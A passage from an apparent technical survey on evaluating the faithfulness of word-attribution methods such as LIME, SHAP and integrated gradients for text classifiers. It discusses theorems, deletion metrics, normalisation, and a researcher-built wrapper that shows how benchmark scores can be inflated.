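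They also criticize the methods for beating random scores on these copies. With BERT on SST-2, for instance, replacing 26% of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order was enough to change the copy's label, compared with 49% in random order. But a model with random top layers still computes its label from the text, so a faithful method should find the words that change it.

### An unstable method or different models

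Attributions can differ between two training runs because the method is noisy or because the models work differently. For LIME and KernelSHAP, which draw random samples, a developer can separate these causes by running the method twice on the same model. Any difference between those runs is sampling noise, and only variation beyond that amount can come from retraining.

The gradient and integrated gradients involve no sampling and depend only on the function that the network computes from the embeddings. Zafar and colleagues used the same embeddings in both models, so if either method gives different scores for the two models on the same text, the models compute different functions, even if they give the same label to most test texts.

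The functions may still differ only trivially. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a model's output changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its gradient by as much as 1. The gradient is then correct and repeatable, but it exaggerates a difference with no practical effect.

Deleting words is a more direct way to check whether two models rely on different words. Suppose an attribution method ranks "superb" highest for one model and "moving" highest for the other. If deleting "superb" changes only the first model's output and deleting "moving" changes only the second's, the models do rely on different words. If both deletions affect both models equally, the method has overstated the difference.

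Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, avoided sampling noise by using layer-wise relevance propagation, which always gives the same scores for the same model and text. They trained CamemBERT, a French BERT-type model, 100 times to tell news from opinion in Belgian press articles, using seeds that changed only the order of the training texts. For comparison, 42 people labelled ten short excerpts and highlighted the words behind their choice, using three colours for three levels of importance.

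To measure how alike the explanations in a group are, they correlate each one with the average of all the others and then average the results. For $m$ explanations $a_1,\dots,a_m$ this is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}\Bigl(a_s,\;\tfrac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t\ne s}a_t\Bigr)$$

With all tokens included, the models score between 0.6 and 0.8 on news and between 0.4 and 0.5 on opinion. These scores are higher than the agreement between two individual models because averaging 99 explanations removes much of the variation among them. If all pairs of models are about equally similar, scores of 0.7 and 0.45 correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.2 between two models.

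Bogaert and colleagues found that models agreed with each other more than people did on the text as a whole, but less on the most important words. When the researchers kept only the top word of each explanation, similarity fell for both groups, but much more for the models. The top words matter most for rationale extraction, so the comparison favours people. It may overstate their advantage, since the researchers drew the ten excerpts from those that all 26 of the first annotators had labelled the same way.

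Sorting the models' scores into four levels, to match the highlighting, brought the two groups closer together. Bogaert and colleagues warn that tied scores alone can raise a correlation, which may explain part of this change.

Every annotator called one excerpt opinion, but 57 models called it news and 43 called it opinion. The two groups of models had almost no top words in common. The "news" models emphasised the verb *autorise* inside a quotation, and the "opinion" models emphasised *raison*, from a phrase meaning "to be right to". The two groups may have used different words, but their scores explain different labels, and even a single model can have different top words for each label.

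How much explanations vary across retrained models also depends on the problem. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs’ Explanations to the Training Randomness*, found that the task had the largest effect, the classes a medium one and the syntactic context the smallest. Stability on one task is therefore a poor guide to stability on another.

Training a model with several random seeds helps when comparing attribution methods, because their ranking may change when the model is retrained. It helps less with explaining a particular decision, because an average over 100 models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and a user needs to know what the one deployed model did.

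### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect settings and a fixed model, because the methods approximate different things. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the classifier $f$ around an input $x_0$. Each method solves

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

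where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models, $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of those changes (the neighbourhood) and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the penalty.

| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts | Slopes |
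| SmoothGrad | Larger random shifts | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous inputs) | Larger random shifts | Outputs |
| Input × gradient | Scaling by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Scaling by any factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Removing random words, mostly few | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Removing random words, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single words | Outputs |

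DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation do not fit this scheme, and Han and colleagues do not analyse attention.

They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d$. The theorem requires a penalty that is zero only when the explanation and the classifier match throughout the neighbourhood. It holds for a classifier of any shape, but the bound is trivial if the classifier is linear, because $d$ is then zero.

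The explanation is one of the linear models, so its error must be at least $d$ on some input. The proof can use any neighbourhood that includes that input.

In the invented film-review model, "superb" and "moving" can each supply the same 0.40, so no sum of separate word effects fits every subset of the words. Even the best sum is off by 0.10 on at least one subset. The occlusion scores match the model's output exactly when one word is missing, but when both adjectives are missing they predict 0.92, which is 0.40 above the true output of 0.52. The Shapley scores are exact for the full and the empty text, but with one adjective missing they predict 0.72 instead of 0.92.

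The theorem still allows one method to suit a given purpose better than the rest, once a developer has specified which changes to the text matter. It also does not show how often large errors occur, since the input with the worst error may be a text that nobody would write.

Han and colleagues suggest that the chosen method should, at a minimum, recover the classifier's weights when the classifier is linear. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion do so for inputs that are either present or absent. Text can be treated as continuous embeddings or as words that are present or absent.

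Their experiments used two tables of numerical data. When they replaced the supposedly unimportant features with zero, integrated gradients, input times gradient and the removal methods did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

Removal methods do not always score best on deletion tests for text. L2 gradients beat every removal method in the tests by Atanasova and colleagues. The theory covers the individual components of a gradient, not the step that reduces hundreds of them to one unsigned score per token.

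### Questions that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some methods can fail in the region a user is asking about. Their result covers methods that satisfy both completeness and a property which they call linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

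The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves slightly, for example whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two possible answers. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of choosing correctly when the first or the second answer is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule the user might follow,

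$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be $x=1$ and the baseline 0. By completeness, the feature's score is $f(1)-f(0)$. Take two models that both output 1 at $x=0$ and at $x=1$. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the first follows $f(x)=x$ and the second follows $f(x)=2-x$. Straight lines connect these pieces to the baseline. The feature's score is 0 in both models, although they respond to a small change in the input in opposite ways. Changing their shared output at the baseline could give both models any other score, still the same for each. The gradient at the input differs between them, at 1 for the first model and -1 for the second.

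The full proof builds a model with many features by adding up functions like these. Linearity then ensures that the other features cannot affect the score.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either answer near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

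The first assumption limits how far the theorem applies to text. Embeddings can vary continuously, so the theorem applies to integrated gradients if the question is about a small shift in an embedding. But someone extracting a rationale usually asks what happens without a word, and a word that is only present or absent has no range of nearby values. The theorem does not cover that case, but attribution scores can mislead there too. In the invented model, "superb" has a Shapley value of 0.20, yet deleting it changes nothing. Conversely, a word in a two-word text has a Shapley value of 0 if it adds 0.20 on its own and subtracts 0.20 next to the other word, although deleting it changes the output.

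The guarantee also concerns the worst-case model, which may be nothing like a trained classifier. On the LSTM, for example, integrated gradients found most of the planted tokens. This is consistent with the theorem, because a token that determines the label is a much easier target than an arbitrary function.

There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond artificial worst cases. For one simple family of polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

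Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then test the model directly. To see whether small changes in a feature affect the output, one can run the model on many changed inputs. If the output cannot change too steeply, enough runs will detect an effect with any desired probability. For ten features together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output over 90% of the time, without false alarms. Questions about deleting words can require far fewer runs. Checking whether a classifier still gives the same label without a particular name takes one extra forward pass, and checking every pair of words in a 20-word review takes 190.

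## Whether the deletion scores can rank methods

Most of the faithfulness rankings so far are based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a fault in these scores would affect the rankings. One known problem is that faithfulness scores can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines two scores as rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations of the same text in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent, as the rationales for "superb moving film" showed.

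In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain a CNN's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They then ranked the methods by sufficiency, and by the share of top tokens they had to delete before the label changed.

| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by tokens deleted before the label changes |
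|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

Only the first and last places swap, but this reverses the order of five of the six pairs of methods. A developer would reject LIME based on sufficiency but choose it based on label changes.

### Telling a method from random scores

To decide which faithfulness scores to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced *diagnosticity*. It is the probability that a faithfulness score $F$ gives the better value to the more faithful of two explanations, $u$ and $v$:

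$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Here $u\succ v$ means $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means $F$ rates $u$ as more faithful than $v$. Nobody knows for certain which of two real explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired explanations from attribution methods with random numbers and assumed that the method's explanation was more faithful. They used LIME, occlusion, and the mean and L2 versions of the gradient and of integrated gradients. They drew 8,000 pairs for each classifier (BERT and a CNN) and each dataset (SST, IMDB and AG News, which contains news articles sorted by topic).

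| Faithfulness score | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability without the top tokens | **76.7** | **75.5** | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Drop in probability with only the top tokens | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of token scores with the probability left as the top tokens go one by one | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
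| Correlation | Correlation of token scores with the effect of deleting each token alone | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of the text to delete before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Most informative token | Whether deleting the top token changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and need few forward passes. The order of these two is less certain, because with 8,000 pairs per dataset, sampling error could account for the 0.4-point gap between them on the CNN.

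The 8.1% in the last row is low because the two explanations usually tie, not because the test usually favours random ones. Deleting a single token rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually get a 0, and a tie does not count as a correct choice.

A diagnosticity of about 75% also understates what a deletion score can do over a whole dataset. The percentage describes single texts, and averaging over hundreds of texts removes much of the random error. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, and diagnosticity can miss them because it only tests whether a score can tell a method from random numbers, which is easier than ordering two good methods, as a ranking requires. Suppose method A is always more faithful than method B, but a faithfulness score always gives A 0.4, B 0.5 and random numbers 0.1. The score's diagnosticity would be 100%, but it would rank B above A every time.

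The assumption behind the pairs is also doubtful for BERT. Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the chance that the random explanation is the more faithful one, and they assume that $\varepsilon$ is small. But the mean gradient identified BERT's planted tokens poorly, probably because its components cancel out. If one of the six methods were no better than random, even a perfect faithfulness metric would score only about 92%.

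A harder test needs pairs of explanations in which researchers know which one is better. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built such pairs for explanations written in sentences. They edited a language model to make two versions, one that treated Berlin as the capital of France and another that treated London as the capital. Both versions should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so one version's reason is an unfaithful explanation of the other's answer. The seven faithfulness scores they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. None of the seven was a deletion score for word rankings, so the result does not carry over directly. Planted shortcuts could supply similar pairs for word rankings.

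### Soft masking and values below one half

Zhao and Aletras (2023) object in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that ordinary deletion scores treat every token in a rationale alike. Two methods that choose the same top five tokens get the same score for a five-token rationale, even if they weight those tokens very differently. Deleting whole words can also produce texts unlike any in the training data.

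Their remedy is the soft versions of the two scores, which the EvalxNLP toolkit also uses. If a method gives token $i$ a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, each component of its embedding survives with probability

$$q_i=\begin{cases}a_i & \text{for soft sufficiency}\\ 1-a_i & \text{for soft comprehensiveness}\end{cases}$$

In BERT-base, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 614 of its 768 components in the sufficiency test and about 154 in the comprehensiveness test. Neither test uses a cut-off $k$, so the whole ranking affects the result.

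Zhao and Aletras compared the soft scores with ordinary ones, using the same normalised formulas as Chrysostomou and Aletras. They applied five attribution methods to BERT-type classifiers on SST, AG News, Evidence Inference and MultiRC. The table gives diagnosticity as a proportion, averaged over the datasets.

| Faithfulness score | Attention | Scaled attention | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Average |
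|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.358 | **0.428** | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.516 | **0.561** | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | **0.400** | 0.383 | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.479 | **0.480** | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.462 |

Soft masking raises the average from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. It helps on most datasets, but soft sufficiency does worse than the ordinary version on AG News (0.294 against 0.385), and soft comprehensiveness does slightly worse on MultiRC (0.406 against 0.434).

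Despite the better averages, the scores still give different rankings of the methods. When the five methods are ranked by how often they beat random numbers, eight of the ten pairs are in opposite orders under ordinary and soft comprehensiveness. Nine of the ten are in opposite orders under soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. DeepLIFT, for example, comes first by soft comprehensiveness and last by soft sufficiency.

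DeepLIFT's first place depends on a single dataset. On SST, its diagnosticity under soft comprehensiveness is 0.562, while the other four methods are between 0.394 and 0.407. Averaged over the other three datasets, all five methods are between 0.554 and 0.570, so the score barely separates them. Soft scores also depend on the size of the token scores, so increasing every token score would usually improve both results without changing the order of the tokens.

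Three of the four averages are below 0.5, which seems to mean that random explanations usually score higher. Zhao and Aletras offer reasons for this. In one medical abstract, DeepLIFT's top tokens repeated the drug name "aliskiren" and words such as "from" and "in". The random tokens were more varied and had slightly higher comprehensiveness (0.853 against 0.813). When a method spreads its scores almost evenly, its top tokens may also matter little more than random ones. A long random rationale can also contain enough evidence by chance to score as well as one chosen by the method.

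Ties are another possible cause, though this is an inference from the formulas. The normalised scores replace negative drops with zero. If deleting either rationale leaves the probability unchanged or raises it, both explanations get a comprehensiveness of zero, and diagnosticity counts the tie as a loss for the method. If a share $t$ of the pairs tie, a method that knows nothing about the model should therefore get

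$$D=\frac{1-t}{2}$$

When a fifth of the pairs are tied, this is 0.40, close to the average for ordinary comprehensiveness. Averaging over five rationale lengths makes exact ties rarer, because a difference at any one length breaks the tie.

Earlier results make it hard to believe that random explanations win so often. On SST, Chrysostomou and Aletras found that scaled attention had twice the comprehensiveness of random scores (0.39 against 0.19), but Zhao and Aletras found that scaled attention beat random scores on only 35% of texts. Both results can hold if many of the other texts were ties or narrow losses. Counting a tie as half a win would make diagnosticity easier to interpret, because 0.5 would always mean no better than chance.

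Readers need the number of ties to tell how much of the improvement from soft masking reflects better discrimination. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports both versions of the scores, so readers can at least see where they disagree.

### Unfamiliar texts and training on masked copies

Ordinary deletion scores depend on a model's output for texts that nobody would write. A common objection is that the probability may drop because the shortened text is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument incomplete because, for a fixed model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the output to change.

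Their own objection is that the random starting weights and other training settings can largely determine that output. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data, so those settings largely determine the output. This misleads readers, who expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

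Some ways of replacing tokens produce inputs less like a model's training data than others. Hase and colleagues hid 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how accurate BERT and RoBERTa remained on SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2. Accuracy stayed highest when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the hidden tokens. Zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. Deleting tokens outright lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below the best option.

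These differences affect comparisons between ERASER, which deletes tokens, and the tests by Atanasova and colleagues, which mask them. Hase and colleagues did not test the unknown-word token, but LIME performed better with it than with the mask token in the planted-token tests on BERT.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on masked texts. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on cut texts by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between replacements. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

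The masked copy keeps the original label, even though the remaining words may no longer support it. According to the paper's supplement, a good model should then learn to give probabilities that fit the visible evidence. If the remaining words come from negative reviews 70% of the time, the model should learn to give "negative" a probability of 0.7.

Training on masked copies can also change which method scores best. On SNLI with ordinary training, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME, with a drop of 11.9 percentage points against LIME's 20.0. With masked copies, LIME did better, with a drop of 27.1 points against 31.0 for Anchors. Other rankings were stable. LIME beat integrated gradients on both deletion scores, on all five datasets in the main comparison and with both kinds of training.

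*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar training method to RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. Some newer language models are trained on masked text from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training includes masked positions, so that it learns to represent missing information.

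Retraining a deployed classifier on masked copies produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original. The masked copies also contain random words, whereas a rationale contains words chosen by a method. Training on real rationales would match the test better, but Hase and colleagues estimate that it could require up to 1,000 times as many forward passes.

### Searching for the best score directly

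Some faithfulness scores favour particular methods by construction, as comprehensiveness at $k=1$ favours occlusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a measure of whether the token scores add up to the change in the output, which any method that satisfies completeness passes automatically. Anyone who accepts a score as the definition of faithfulness can skip attribution and search directly for the rationale that scores best.

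Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of search. The best, parallel local search, starts from ten random rationales. At each step it swaps tokens in and out of a rationale and keeps the change if the deletion score improves. They compared it with random search, which tries many random rationales and keeps the best. Most methods had about 1,000 forward and backward passes for each explanation. The table shows drops in percentage points for BERT classifiers trained on masked copies.

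| Measure | Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | SNLI | 27.1 | 32.9 | 15.4 | **14.2** |
| | BoolQ | -1.6 | 9.1 | -2.5 | **-3.5** |
| | Evidence Inference | -14.9 | -3.0 | -12.7 | **-20.3** |
| | FEVER | 0.4 | 5.0 | -1.2 | **-3.7** |
| | MultiRC | -5.9 | 4.7 | -6.0 | **-9.8** |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | SNLI | 75.3 | 43.2 | 84.6 | **86.2** |
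| | BoolQ | 36.3 | 12.2 | 31.6 | **47.8** |
| | Evidence Inference | 34.0 | 20.9 | 26.5 | **38.7** |
| | FEVER | 22.1 | 13.7 | 18.8 | **24.1** |
| | MultiRC | **28.6** | 11.8 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

Local search has the best score in nine of the ten rows. Random search beats LIME on sufficiency in four of the five datasets, though one of these margins is tiny. Trying many candidates can therefore produce a rationale with a very good sufficiency score without any insight into how the model works. On comprehensiveness, LIME beats random search on every dataset except SNLI.

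LIME compares more favorably with the search methods when they are limited to 250 passes per rationale length. It was significantly better than search in 8 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 15.

The plain gradient did very badly in these tests. On SNLI with ordinary training, its comprehensiveness was 7.1, compared with 82.2 for LIME. But Hase and colleagues summed the gradient's components, which ranks tokens the same way as taking the mean and should cause the same cancellation in BERT. They did not test the L2 norm, so their result is not evidence against it.

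Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use beam search to order the tokens, adding one token at a time and keeping the most promising partial orderings at each step. Beam search had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and LIME was the best of the standard methods. Keeping more than ten partial orderings improved the results little. They conclude that if these two scores are the measure of quality, there is no reason not to use the search itself to produce explanations.

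That conclusion is conditional. De Cao and colleagues objected to such searches with the example of a model that decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to produce the answer "more 8s", so it is a perfect rationale by sufficiency, even though the model counted every 8 and every 1. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, and that people who want to know which tokens the model processed should define that question formally and search for its answer.

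The reply is reasonable, but it implies that sufficiency measures something narrower than faithfulness. A method that spread its scores over all the 8s would describe this model better than a method that found only one, even though the two would tie on sufficiency. The single 8 is a good answer for a developer who only wants a short passage that preserves the prediction.

Search is still useful for showing how close a method comes to the best possible score. Hase and colleagues checked every possible rationale for 500 short SST-2 texts. With ordinary training, the best possible comprehensiveness was 56.3 and LIME reached 52.4, or 93% of it, so no other method could beat LIME by much on that score.

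### Limits that depend on the model

The best and worst possible deletion scores differ between models, even when the attributions are perfect. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models that take four inputs, each equal to 1:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1, and the correct attributions are simply the weights, $(0.2,0.3,0.1,0.4)$ and $(0,0.1,0.7,0.2)$. Edin and colleagues compute AOPC by removing the inputs one at a time and averaging the drop over all the steps. Removing the most important inputs first gives comprehensiveness:

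$$\begin{aligned}
f_1:&\quad \tfrac14(0.4+0.7+0.9+1.0)=0.75\\
f_2:&\quad \tfrac14(0.7+0.9+1.0+1.0)=0.90
\end{aligned}$$

Removing the least important inputs first measures sufficiency, and gives 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. The second model looks better on both scores only because it relies mainly on one input. Chrysostomou and Aletras's normalisation would not change the scores, because it divides by the drop in output when all the inputs are removed, which is 1 for both models.

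The range of possible deletion scores also depends on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues compare a model in which either member of a pair is enough, $0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4)$, with one that needs both members, $0.7(x_1\land x_2)+0.3(x_3\land x_4)$. Depending on the order in which inputs are removed, comprehensiveness (measured as AOPC) ranges from 0.325 to 0.60 for the "either" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "both" model. The worst possible ranking for the "both" model therefore scores higher than the best possible ranking for the "either" model.

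To make models comparable, Edin and colleagues rescale each score between its lower and upper limits for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{upper}}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}$$

This rescaling formula comes from the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which must be a misprint because no score could then be above zero. After rescaling, perfect attributions get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 for both linear models.

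The rescaling also works on the invented review. AOPC ranges from 0.147 to 0.273 depending on the removal order of "superb", "moving" and "film". The Shapley ranking reaches the upper limit, so its rescaled score is 1. Occlusion removes "film" first and has an AOPC of 0.153, which gives a rescaled score of only 0.05.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every deletion order, which is feasible only for very short texts. Beam search can approximate them. Keeping five partial orderings at a time, it took about a minute for a 100-token text on an A100 graphics processor and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. Models trained on AG News needed 1,000 partial orderings before the limits stabilized.

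AOPC limits vary widely between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 is close to the best possible value for the RoBERTa but far from it for the BERT.

Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalising, using eight attribution methods and several transformers. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means that the order did not change.

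| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising the scores changes the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods, except when the ranking is by sufficiency on SNLI. The lowest $\tau$ for methods is 0.81, so even in that case about 90% of the pairs of methods stay in the same order.

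Within one model and one text, normalising cannot reorder the methods, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. The small changes in the table come from averaging over texts. Suppose method A leads by 0.1 on a text whose limits are 0.2 apart, and method B leads by 0.2 on a text whose limits are 0.8 apart. B has the better average before normalising. After normalising, A leads by 0.5 on its text and B by 0.25 on the other, so A has the better average.

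This criticism therefore undermines comparisons between classifiers but leaves rankings of methods on a single classifier mostly unaffected. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared AOPC across models, including those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, Li and colleagues, and Hase and colleagues. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still makes such comparisons, using the two original AOPC scores to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of LIME and KernelSHAP.

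The exhaustive search on SST-2 shows how such a comparison can mislead. Training on masked copies lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 52.4 to 45.8, but it also lowered the best possible value from 56.3 to 49.3. LIME reached 93% of the best possible value in both cases, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it became less faithful.

Some differences between models remain after normalising. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the best of the eight methods, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT trained on IMDB but 0.44 for a RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa combines words in ways that break the methods' assumptions, though they did not test this.

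### Raising the scores without changing the rationales

A developer can also raise the deletion scores on purpose. Cut texts look different from whole documents, so a classifier can detect them and give whichever output scores best. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper that does this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. The title refers to the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

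The wrapper contains the original classifier and a second BERT, which detects whether an input is a whole text, a rationale on its own, or a text without its rationale. The wrapper returns the original classifier's output for a whole text. It gives the label "positive" a probability of 1 for a rationale that belongs to that label, and 0 for a text with such a rationale removed. If the original probability was 0.7 and the detector makes no mistakes, comprehensiveness is 0.7 and sufficiency is -0.3, the best possible values for that prediction.

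Hsia and colleagues used the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. The table gives comprehensiveness before and after they added the wrapper.

| Method | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | **0.89** | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | **0.73** |
| LIME | **0.38** | 0.82 | **0.09** | **0.73** |

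The wrapper left the classifiers' F1 unchanged at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ, but it reversed the order of the three methods on film reviews. It even raised the scores of random rationales, which reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on MultiRC, compared with 0.31 for LIME without the wrapper.

Sufficiency improved less, especially on film reviews, because the original classifier was already confident when given only the rationale. Its average probability for the predicted label was 85.8% with only the rationale and 77.7% with the rationale removed. The wrapper could therefore improve the scores much more by lowering the second probability than by raising the first.

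The wrapped scores depend on how well the detector recognises each method's cut texts. On BoolQ, the detector was right 91.8% of the time for attention and more than 99% for the other two methods. Attention also has the lowest wrapped score.

The wrapped classifier's higher deletion score gives no information about how it handles whole reviews. One could treat it as a different model whose behaviour the deletion scores describe correctly, since deleting the rationale does destroy its prediction. But this behaviour occurs only on cut texts, which users never submit.

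The claim that the explanations stay the same is also easier to accept for attention than for LIME, because attention comes from a single run on the whole text. LIME runs the model on many shortened texts, so its explanation of the wrapped model stays the same only if the detector classifies those texts as whole documents.

The wrapper is a deliberate trick and gives no reason to think that an ordinary classifier favours one method in this way. The example matters most for claims that a new training method makes explanations more faithful. Training can change how a model responds to cut texts while barely changing its behaviour on whole texts, and the deletion scores alone cannot distinguish this change from better explanations.

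Scoring rationales with a separate model does not solve the problem either. EVAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, trains an evaluator model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the label from the rationale. Hsia and colleagues gave the evaluator words that were typical of the predicted label in the training data, using nothing else from the classifier to choose them. With ten words per film review, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%. With 100 words it was 92.4%, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5% on the full reviews.

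## The same comparisons on prompted generative models

Nearly all the classifiers in the comparisons above have a separate output for each label. Developers can also classify texts by giving a general-purpose language model an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word", and reading the word it generates. This requires few or no labelled examples. The attribution methods still work, but the developer must decide which part of the output to explain and how to treat the instruction.

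### Choosing the output to explain

A generative model produces text one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An attribution method needs a single number to explain, usually the logit or probability of the token that names the label. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) prompted Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, to output only the label, and they used single-token label words. When the output matched a label word, they explained that word. Otherwise they explained the first token of the output. If a model writes "The review is positive", the scores show which input words led the model to begin with "The", so they are no use as a rationale for the label.

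Some labels take several tokens. The log-probability of a label $y$ after a prompt $x$ is then a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The token where the possible labels diverge mostly determines the model's decision. If the labels are "not urgent" and "not serious", explaining the first token only shows why the model wrote "not". *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains a fixed response instead of a single label word. It tests its methods on six language models but only seven prompts, which is too few to rank methods for classification.

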